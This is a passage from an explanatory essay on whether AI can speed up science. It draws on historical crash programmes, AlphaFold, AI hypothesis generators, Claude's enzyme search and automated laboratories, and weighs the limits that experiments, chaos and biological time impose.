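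Scientific work took only 8% of the Manhattan Project's money, while construction took about two-thirds. These shares understate how much the science mattered. Ord points out that no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war, whatever it paid. AI could relieve that shortage, but a country would still need the factories. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) used the project's costs and staffing to judge what Germany could have done. They concluded that Germany lacked the resources for a uranium bomb, and that it could have made a few plutonium bombs only if it had started an aggressive project by about mid-1940.

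### A superconductor found quickly and used slowly

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material could do this rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to less than 30. Many physicists thought theory ruled out anything much higher. Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, reported a ceramic that worked at around 30 to 35 K. Within a year, researchers in Alabama and Houston had found YBCO, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen that worked at 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate of increase at 0.41 K a year. At that rate, the rise from 35 K to 93 K would have taken about 141 years.

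The Alabama laboratory was small and poorly equipped for the job. According to the American Physical Society's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, the researchers quickly confirmed their result by replacing the liquid helium in their apparatus with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, and finding that the material still superconducted. A small team could win this race because a new ceramic was quick and inexpensive to make and test, and the result was unmistakable.

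Turning YBCO into useful wire was much harder. Larbalestier (2023), in *Thoughts on the influence of Alex Mueller on high magnetic field technology*, recalls that in 1987 his wire carried 30 to 50 times less current for its thickness than ordinary superconducting wire. The ceramic consists of many small crystals, and current passes poorly between them unless they line up.

| Year | Step towards a YBCO magnet |
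|---|---|
| 1987 | Researchers discover YBCO |
| 1992 | A Japanese team publishes a way to line up its crystals on metal tape |
| Early 2000s | Tape begins to match ordinary superconducting wire |
| 2007 | The company SuperPower succeeds in pilot production |
| 2017 | A Florida laboratory tests a 32-tesla magnet, funded in 2010 |
| 2021 | The company Bruker begins delivering commercial magnets that use such tape |

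The first real commercial magnets therefore came 34 years after the discovery. Some of that delay might have been avoidable. Companies spent about 15 years on a rival ceramic whose crystals they could never align well enough, and the better method had been published for much of that time. But somebody still had to learn how to make a many-layered tape in long lengths without faults. Cost also held the technology back. Engineers built working superconducting power cables and motors, but the United States cut those programmes from about 2010 because nobody had an obvious way to make the wire affordable.

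The temperature record also rose more slowly after its jump. It passed 130 K in 1993, and in March 2026 Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, reported 151 K at ordinary pressure. The record therefore rose by at most 21 K in 33 years, or about 0.6 K a year, which is not far above the rate before 1986. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that the new material stays stable for about three days at 77 K, so it is still far from use as a wire.

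### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. Most of the reading happened in a short burst. In June 2000, the project announced a draft covering about 90% of the genome, up from only about a tenth some 15 months earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares write that researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, but the draft came nearly three years before the end.

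New automated sequencing machines made the burst possible, and competition from the company Celera, founded in 1998, gave researchers on the public project a reason to hurry. Few steps had to wait for others, since laboratories could read millions of DNA fragments in any order and let computers assemble them. Faster machines directly speed up a project like this. If a laboratory doubles its output every year for 13 years, it does three-quarters of its work in the last two.

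However, the project sequenced the easier parts of the genome first. The sequence it declared complete in 2003 left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that researchers could not piece together with the machines of the time. Another group filled in nearly all of the missing sequence in 2022, using machines that read much longer fragments.

### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled on the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the final large trial began on 27 July. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, and the United States authorised Moderna's on 18 December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was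 about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

Design took two of the 342 days between the release of the SARS-CoV-2 sequence and the authorisation of Moderna's vaccine, or 0.6%. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. It could have saved more by improving trials or manufacturing, or by doing the earlier research sooner.

The research behind the Covid-19 vaccines had gone on for decades. Moderna and Pfizer both used messenger RNA, which causes cells to make a viral protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that it did not provoke a harmful immune reaction. Researchers working on MERS, a related disease, had also learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

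Governments did much to shorten the rest of the process. They paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. Companies also overlapped trial stages that they normally run one after another.

The rapid spread of COVID-19 sped up the final vaccine trials. Pfizer's main trial had about 43,000 participants, and its result was based on 170 cases of the disease. Of these, 162 were in people who had received a placebo and eight in people who had received the vaccine, an effectiveness of about 95%. If the disease had been rarer, the company would have had to wait much longer for 170 people to fall ill.

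Running many projects at once mattered here too, because experts could not reliably tell beforehand which candidates would succeed. Merck abandoned both its Covid-19 vaccines in January 2021 after weak early results. CureVac's vaccine used messenger RNA, like the successful Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, but was only about 48% effective in its final trial.

### Efforts that stayed slow

Urgency and public money do not always produce results like these. In 1984 the American health secretary said she hoped to have a vaccine against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later, researchers still had no vaccine that worked well enough to license. HIV mutates extremely fast, and the immune system almost never clears it unaided. Most people recover from COVID-19, so vaccine designers knew from the start that an immune response could defeat the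 coronavirus.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two crash programmes with federal energy research. The United States increased its spending on energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, but most observers consider the results less successful than the bomb or the Moon landings. The bomb only had to work, whereas energy technology must also compete with coal and gas on price.

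Fusion power has been slower still. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, and the United States first did this on a large scale in a bomb in 1952. But as of August 2026, only one machine had achieved net fusion energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, got 3.15 megajoules out of its fuel in December 2022 after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to it. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

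Engineers knew that fusion works but not how to control it. Hot fuel leaks heat and becomes unstable in ways that researchers often discovered only by building a larger machine. A fusion programme has high latency because each machine takes years to build, and considerable serial depth because each machine's results shape the next. Low funding also caused part of the delay, since the United States spent much less than its planners in 1976 had thought a fast programme would require.

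Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to speed up fusion development by building smaller reactors with stronger magnets made from YBCO-based tape. Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reported the company's latest funding in July 2026. According to Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure*, the company aims for net energy in 2027 and power on the grid in the early 2030s. If it succeeds, YBCO, which broke a record within months, will have taken about 45 years to help supply electricity to the grid.

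### What intelligence could add

The bomb, genome and vaccine programmes relied on science that was already largely understood when the main effort began. Researchers could find the superconductor YBCO without that understanding because trial and error was so quick. An AI could make up for weak theory by improving it or by planning more trials, but it could not make a trial that required a reactor as quick and easy as baking a ceramic.

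All four efforts also had a clear test of success. The test for YBCO required a flask of liquid nitrogen, while the test for the vaccines required tens of thousands of volunteers and several months. AI might find faster tests, as the Alabama team did, but people would have to trust those tests before acting on the results.

Trying many approaches in parallel requires building and testing as well as ideas. AI could supply a hundred bomb designs or vaccine candidates where people had supplied ten, but the Manhattan Project's alternatives included enormous factories, and each vaccine needed its own trial. AI would add most where each attempt needs few resources, as with DNA fragments and new ceramics. Elsewhere it could still help by rejecting bad candidates early, though it might reject good ones too. Ord suggests that if the Americans had foreseen the trouble with plutonium, they might have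 given up on it, even though it went on to provide the more economical bomb.

Governments supplied the money and relaxed the usual procedures because of a war and a pandemic. A good adviser can influence such decisions, as Oliphant did, and one of the most useful things an adviser can offer is confidence that a project will succeed. The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima, when it knew that such a weapon was possible. An AI with a strong record of correct predictions might persuade a government to spend heavily before anyone had shown that a technology worked. Without an emergency, it would be harder to persuade people to take risks that they had accepted only because thousands were dying every day.

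Earlier groundwork is the hardest ingredient to judge, because not all of the decades it took were necessary. Karikó struggled for years to win grants for her work on RNA, and her university demoted her in 1995. More researchers, human or AI, could have taken up neglected ideas sooner and worked on many of them at once, but they would still have needed experiments on cells and animals to find out which were right.

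## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each round takes six weeks, and each depends on the result of the one before. The project takes 120 weeks, or about 2.3 years, even if the researchers need no time to think between rounds. If choosing better experiments cuts the 20 rounds to five, the project takes 30 weeks. So if the rounds can't be shortened, the time better reasoning saves depends on how many rounds it can remove.

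### Trading rounds for experiments

Suppose a chemist wants to find the exact point at which a reaction stops working, on a scale with 1,048,576 steps. A test in the middle shows which half of the scale contains the point, so 20 tests are enough if each halves the remaining range. If the chemist instead runs 15 evenly spaced tests at once, each round narrows the range to a sixteenth of its size, and five rounds are enough.

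| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Time at six weeks a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 2.3 years |
| 15 | 5 | 75 | 30 weeks |
| 1,023 | 2 | 2,046 | 12 weeks |
| 1,048,575 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 6 weeks |

Saving time by running more tests at once requires more and more laboratory capacity. Reasoning can save time with less capacity. If the chemist can work out from theory that the point lies within a particular stretch of 32 steps, it can be found with five tests in a row, or in a single round with 31 tests at once.

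This chemist knows in advance what to test in each round, but often a result changes what researchers need to find out. When Los Alamos physicists learned that plutonium from a reactor would not work in their main bomb design, they had to develop a different one, and more tests of the first design would not have shown them how to build it. A better theorist might have foreseen the problem, but only with enough knowledge of how plutonium forms in a reactor. Researchers have so far measured AI's skill at choosing experiments mainly in AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

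### When a calculation is enough

A calculation can replace a measurement if scientists know the relevant laws, can solve the equations, and have enough data to set the starting values and check the answer. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they meet all three conditions.

Even when the laws are known, the equations may be too hard to solve. Quantum mechanics describes the electrons in a material very accurately, but the exact description of a group of interacting particles grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle can be in one of two states, describing n of them takes 2^n numbers, which is about a thousand trillion for 50 particles and a thousand trillion times as many for 100. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work well for many molecules and badly for some other materials, including the ceramic superconductors. Better reasoning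 can produce an approximation that makes a new class of problems solvable, but researchers still have to compare it with measurements to find out where it fails.

DeBardeleben points out that a simulation also depends on measured inputs, and expects old, well-kept data to become more valuable as researchers run more simulations, because they can use the data to judge where the results are reliable. A simulation can save experiments without being very accurate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidate materials work, and that a simulation passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. That leaves 90 good materials and 495 bad ones to test, so a laboratory would succeed about once in every 6.5 attempts instead of once in 100. It would also miss ten materials that work, and could not identify them from the simulation's results.

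### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially even if the equations are perfect:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow, and 1/λ is the time an error takes to become about 2.7 times larger. A forecast is useful until its error exceeds what the user can tolerate, so

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

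Suppose errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, and a forecaster can tolerate an error ten times as large as the initial one. The forecast horizon is then ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely raises the tolerable ratio from 10 to 10,000 but extends the horizon only to about 9.2/λ. If 1/λ were three days, the forecast would be useful for about four weeks instead of one. The gain for real weather would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

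More intelligence does not change λ, the rate at which small errors grow, and it cannot recover a detail of the atmosphere that nobody measured. Whether this matters depends on how far ahead someone needs to predict. The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but their 1/λ is about five million years, so astronomers can predict next century's eclipses but not where the Earth will be in its orbit 100 million years from now.

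Averages are often easier to predict than details. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Engineers can also control a system that they cannot predict for long. Some fighter aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, so a computer measures their motion and corrects it many times a second. Its predictions have to hold only until the next correction. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to an AI that plans a long sequence of events in advance without taking new measurements, but a weaker one to an AI that designs a machine, because a designer can choose designs in which errors die out.

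### What AlphaFold replaced

Computation has replaced laboratory work most successfully in the study of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but Anirban Mahapatra, a microbiologist writing in the Hindustan Times, notes that finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

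Physicists understand the forces between atoms well enough to simulate protein folding, but each step of a typical simulation covers only about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold therefore requires about 500 billion steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold avoids this calculation by learning from measured protein shapes. It also compares the protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

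The measured shapes came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 structures by 2020. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million, over 1,000 times as many. Even at one month each, measuring that many would take about 17 million years of laboratory time. Laboratory measurements were also essential for showing that AlphaFold worked. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

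AlphaFold therefore supports both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that existing data contained far more information than people had extracted, while their critics can reply that the data took half a century to collect and happened to suit the problem unusually well. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* likewise attributes the program's strength to its narrow, specialised data, and few other fields have a comparable archive.

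The program also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes this as one reason scientists value it, since they can tell when to use another method. A researcher can safely skip a test only if she knows which predictions to trust. The company has not solved the problem of estimating reliability for more open-ended scientific reasoning.

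AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but it does not show what a protein does in a living cell, how its movements matter, or whether blocking it would help a patient. Mahapatra gives the example of KRAS, a protein that drives some cancers when faulty. Scientists knew it was a good target, but it is smooth and compact, with almost nowhere for a drug to attach. Regulators approved the first drug aimed directly at it in 2021, nearly 40 years after scientists identified it as a target. Mahapatra thinks AI might have sooner found a hidden pocket where a drug could attach, though the drug would still have needed chemistry and trials.

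Alzheimer's disease is harder because nobody is sure what to target. For decades, researchers concentrated on amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. Many drugs designed to remove it failed, and the newer ones that do clear it slow the disease only modestly. Even a perfect model of the protein's structure would not show whether the drugs remove it too late or whether other causes matter more. Trials are now testing whether earlier treatment works better.

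Software can do much more when the problem depends mainly on shape. Designing a small protein that sticks tightly to a chosen target used to take engineers months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two of Anthropic's Claude models did this largely on their own in sessions of up to 48 hours. They ran existing design and folding programs and screened the candidates by computer before anyone made them. This removed rounds of laboratory trial and error, though binding is an early step towards a medicine.

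### Hypotheses from the published record

Google's Co-Scientist handles less well-defined questions. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and AI agents built on the company's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and revise the best.

In 2024 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the AI system Co-Scientist a question that his team had answered but not yet published. Certain pieces of DNA, some of which help bacteria resist antibiotics, travel between cells in shells like those of a virus. A shell needs a tail to get into a cell, and a virus's tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so Penadés asked how the same kind of DNA had spread to so many species. Within two days, Co-Scientist gave five explanations and ranked first the one his team had reached, that the shells pick up tails from many different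 viruses. Google DeepMind reports that the team had spent most of a decade reaching this answer.

The material given to Co-Scientist included a 2023 paper by the team, which had already reported that these shells take tails from viruses. At the time, the team thought this happened only when the virus was in the same cell. They later found that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that all the necessary pieces had been published and that the system put them together. Some of the team's years of work had gone into producing those pieces, so having Co-Scientist earlier could not have saved all of that time.

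The result still matters because people often fail to combine published facts, as the history of the lithium-ion battery shows. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the other explanations opened new lines of research in their laboratories. *ay ay ay ai* quotes Penadés as saying that his team had never thought of one of these explanations and is now working on it.

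The time a list like this saves depends on what researchers would have done without it. Suppose each of five explanations takes a year to test and only one is right. A team that tests them one at a time in random order needs three years on average, and a good ranking can cut this to one. A team that can test all five at once needs one year either way, so the ranking saves money but no time. The list saves the most time when it includes a correct explanation that nobody would otherwise have thought of for years.

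The quality of the average hypothesis is also hard to judge. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found across 203 research goals that hypotheses scored higher the longer the system worked, with no sign of levelling off on a harder set of 15. But the scores came from the system's own tournament. When experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36 (1 was the top), but random ranking would give an average of 2.5.

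More thinking about the same literature may eventually stop helping. DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which Pal and colleagues let an AI system build a network of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system was still adding and linking concepts, but the new ones took it no further from where it had started. DeBardeleben suggests that at some point a real-world test becomes more useful than another round of thought.

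### Drug candidates in a dish

Co-Scientist's medical suggestions have undergone some laboratory tests. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He chose two from his own knowledge and reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate.

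Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five were going to work, random choice would put both among the system's three 30% of the time. The tests are better evidence that the system can find candidates worth pursuing, but they do not show that either drug would heal a patient's liver after 20 years of scarring.

Gottweis and colleagues also looked for approved drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They had the system search a list of 2,300 drugs, and cancer specialists reviewed 30 of its top suggestions and chose an initial five to test in the laboratory. Some of the system's proposals killed leukaemia cells at doses that patients could plausibly receive. Gottweis and colleagues say these tests check whether an idea is viable but do not replace the usual animal studies and trials.

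Narrowing 2,300 drugs to five saves a great deal of screening but may save less time than that reduction suggests, because a well-equipped laboratory can test thousands of drugs on cells at once. It saves more time if the five drugs are more likely to succeed in the later stages, where each test takes months or years. Nobody can know whether they are until more of these candidates have gone through those stages.

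### A new enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, and produced 19 reports for people to review (Constantin 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). This kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to an Anthropic statement cited by Scripps News.

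One AI agent noticed a repeating pattern, similar to the one in CRISPR, while reading the DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software would have missed the pattern because it looks only for features specified beforehand. Human experts notice such oddities, but they cannot read billions of sequences.

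The agents also found published data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria, which showed that the repeats produced large amounts of RNA. In at least this case, existing data took the place of a new experiment. Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in their own lab that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. Its function was unknown in early October, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the function as unknown after an update on 28 October.

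Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. He told the New York Times that he had come across the same enzymes in 2022 and had been studying them since (article also in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). His team had analysed the same data from the 2022 experiment and recognised the repeats more than a year before the announcement. They had not published this, but had shared drafts and findings with Claude while using it for writing and coding.

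Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that the company had taken his work, and that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than the word "autonomous" suggests. Part of the finding was already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 study that described one such enzyme and a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. In November, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), the editors of a medical journal, cited the case in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* as a reason for researchers' unease about sharing unpublished work with AI tools.

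The search would be much weaker evidence that AI can discover things by reasoning from public data if Claude had somehow learned of Mestre's findings. If it had not, it reproduced in a day of computing an observation that took a specialist longer to make. Either way, spotting the enzymes seems to have been a small part of the work, since Mestre was still studying them four years later. Biologists still have to run experiments to find out whether the enzyme works, which RNAs it uses and what the virus gains from it, and some of these experiments will depend on the results of others.

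A later project also used computation to find candidates and experiments to test them. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles that scientists first found in rat cells in 1986. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, and found them in many groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers put candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced protein that they could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles. Resemblance to the vault protein was therefore a useful guide to which proteins would assemble, but it was wrong, or at least unconfirmed, for the other eight.

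Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told *Science* that earlier work had suggested the database result, and that the real advance was the experimental proof that the particles form. Since 1986, biologists have proposed about a dozen theories of what vaults do, but have confirmed none of them. Another theory would probably help less than an experiment that could distinguish between the existing ones. An AI might well design that experiment, but somebody would still have to run it.

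## Automated laboratories and the queue of untested ideas

Biologists could test far more theories if experiments were quicker and cheaper to run. Automated laboratories are the main attempt to make them so. They clearly produce more results, but how much sooner a result arrives depends on what was delaying the researchers.

### How an automated laboratory works

The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has an automated laboratory in Boston that users can control remotely. It consists of carts that each hold one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser or an incubator, and a robotic arm. A track carries samples from cart to cart. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to this laboratory for a project that Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each round had five steps:

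1. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the machines could not carry out, for example because they used a chemical that was not in stock.
3. Other software turned the remaining designs into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots dispensed the ingredients into plastic plates with 384 small wells and put the plates in an incubator.
5. An instrument measured the results, and the data went back to GPT-5 for the next batch.

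The robots can work through the night and dispense thousands of tiny doses, and the model can start planning a new batch as soon as the data arrive. None of this makes a reaction finish earlier or a cell divide faster. Busy instruments also cause delays. Most of these reactions needed 20 hours in the incubator, but some stayed for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy with other work.

If a reaction takes one day and people spend four more days planning it, preparing it and reading the results, robots that do this work in a few hours shorten the experiment from five days to just over one. If the experiment requires growing cells for 30 days, the same robots shorten it only from 34 days to just over 30.

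Many experiments are also hard to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that robots are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder.

### More than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds

OpenAI and Ginkgo wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Biologists break open bacteria, collect the molecular machinery inside, and add DNA and many chemicals. The ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a good recipe takes many trials. The test protein glows, which makes its quantity easy to measure.

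According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 of these mixtures in the six main rounds, which took six months.

The experiment tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds, with an average of almost 5,000 mixtures in each. Six rounds of 20 hours take five days, whereas testing the mixtures one after another, at 20 hours each, would take 67 years. But GPT-5 had only five opportunities to learn from one round before designing the next.

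Those five days of incubation were about 3% of the six months. People spent some of the rest preparing materials and solving problems. Identical samples gave very different yields at first, so Ginkgo's staff changed several of the chemical solutions. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, switched to a different DNA design and improved the bacterial extract. The last three rounds went faster but still took two months, or about 20 days each. Reaction speed therefore did not hold this project back, and a laboratory with more machines and quicker preparation might have finished a round in a few days.

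It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the model could read the paper reporting the earlier record, it proposed several of the cheaper ingredients that had made that record possible. But the big jump in performance came in the fourth round, when the model first had that paper, internet access and data-analysis tools, and the lab also began using the new DNA and better extract. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

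The record $422 figure also depended on small tubes that people filled by hand, where the protein had more oxygen. The same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' 384-well plates. When the team used another of its best recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet shown that the savings extend to other proteins.

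Automated laboratories can also run long chains of experiments if each one is quick. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University that makes light-emitting crystals inside tiny flowing droplets. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, an average of six minutes each, and used the results to choose what to try next. If each reaction took 20 hours, a chain of 120 experiments would take 100 days.

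### Seventeen days of experiments and two years of argument

The best-known automated laboratory is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders such as oxides. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces and scan the product with X-rays. Software then identifies the compounds in the product from the X-ray pattern. If less than half of the product is the intended material, the software proposes another recipe.

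In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the materials was new in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the A-Lab's targets had each element in its own position. X-rays sometimes cannot distinguish these two arrangements, and the team judged that software could not yet interpret the X-ray patterns reliably.

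In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team explain that they had meant the materials were new to the laboratory's software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one material that was in the software's training data, then checked the X-ray patterns of the other 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36, and the other four were inconclusive. The corrected total is 36 out of 57, but it includes materials in which some of the elements share positions. It took about two years to settle what the 17 days of experiments had shown. The A-Lab can make many of the powders that researchers ask for, but this experiment is not good evidence that it can discover materials quickly.

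The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), also shows how automation can save furnace time. It reports that the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, or about 21 a day. The software recorded which compounds reacted with each other. If a new recipe would lead to the same intermediate compounds as one that had already failed, the laboratory could skip the remaining tests. For some targets, this cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%.

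Slow reactions still hindered 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. The robots kept samples at full heat for only four hours, which freed the furnaces for more recipes but was too short for some reactions to finish. The researchers made two of the missing materials by grinding the failed samples again by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

By June 2026, the A-Lab was working at about 100 times the pace of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). This probably refers to throughput, since a robot cannot make a furnace heat powder any faster. If a rack jams at night, the robots often cannot fix it, and work stops until a graduate student wakes up, logs in and looks through the laboratory's cameras.

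### How much faster a whole project could go

A research project also involves reading, planning, analysis and publication. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks. It classes eight as cognitive and one, carrying out the experiment, as physical.

From a review of published speedups, they estimate that the AI of early 2025 could make both kinds of task about twice as fast. They think that far more capable future systems could make physical tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster. Some biological processes would take as long as before, so the total time is

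T = C/c + P/p + B

Here C is the time for cognitive tasks, P is the time for physical work that machines can speed up, and B is the biological time that they cannot. The speedups for C and P are c and p, respectively. Hebenstreit and colleagues apply this to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of physical work and three months of fixed biological time. The table shows how many months the project would take.

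| Cognitive tasks | Physical work at old speed | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At old speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With both maximum speedups, the project is ten times as fast, and the three fixed months make up 83% of the remaining time. If nine of the 12 laboratory months were fixed instead of three, the project would take 9.4 months and be less than four times as fast.

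The estimates of 25 and 100 are much less certain than the arithmetic. They come from 20 figures in 16 publications, which measured different things in different ways. One figure is a software company's own estimate for its coding assistant. Another comes from a doctoral student who reported repeating years of work in a week on an automated platform. The speedup of 15 to 50 times listed for a protein-engineering project assumes it could run without interruption. The project actually took six months, compared with the usual six to 12.

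Some of the figures also measure throughput. One robot carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, handling 16 samples at a time. A person who needed half a day for each experiment would have taken 344 days, so the robot was about 40 times faster. But the individual reactions were not 40 times shorter, and a project that had to run its experiments one after another would gain much less. Hebenstreit and colleagues recognise the difference between throughput and speed, but their formula applies a single divisor to all the physical work that machines can speed up.

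Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, so these tasks include a lot of waiting. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper per round. AI could write a review in minutes, but the wait would shrink only if journals accepted AI reviews or got human reviewers to respond sooner.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the maximum speedups with projects they had led. These projects had taken six years on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks. All seven who rated experiment design thought a hundredfold speedup was too high, and seven of eight thought the same for generating hypotheses. For carrying out experiments, seven of eight thought even a 25-fold speedup was too high. They were more open to large gains in ethics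 approval and writing papers. One said that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to wait three months to see the effect of a treatment.

Eight people are too few to represent biomedical research, and they were judging future machines that none of them had used. They could also reject a hundredfold speedup and still expect a large one. If cognitive tasks became ten times faster and physical work five times faster, the imaginary project would take 7.2 months, a fivefold gain. The review covers publications only up to March 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the review's estimate of a twofold speedup for cognitive tasks is probably out of date.

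### Ideas that wait for a test

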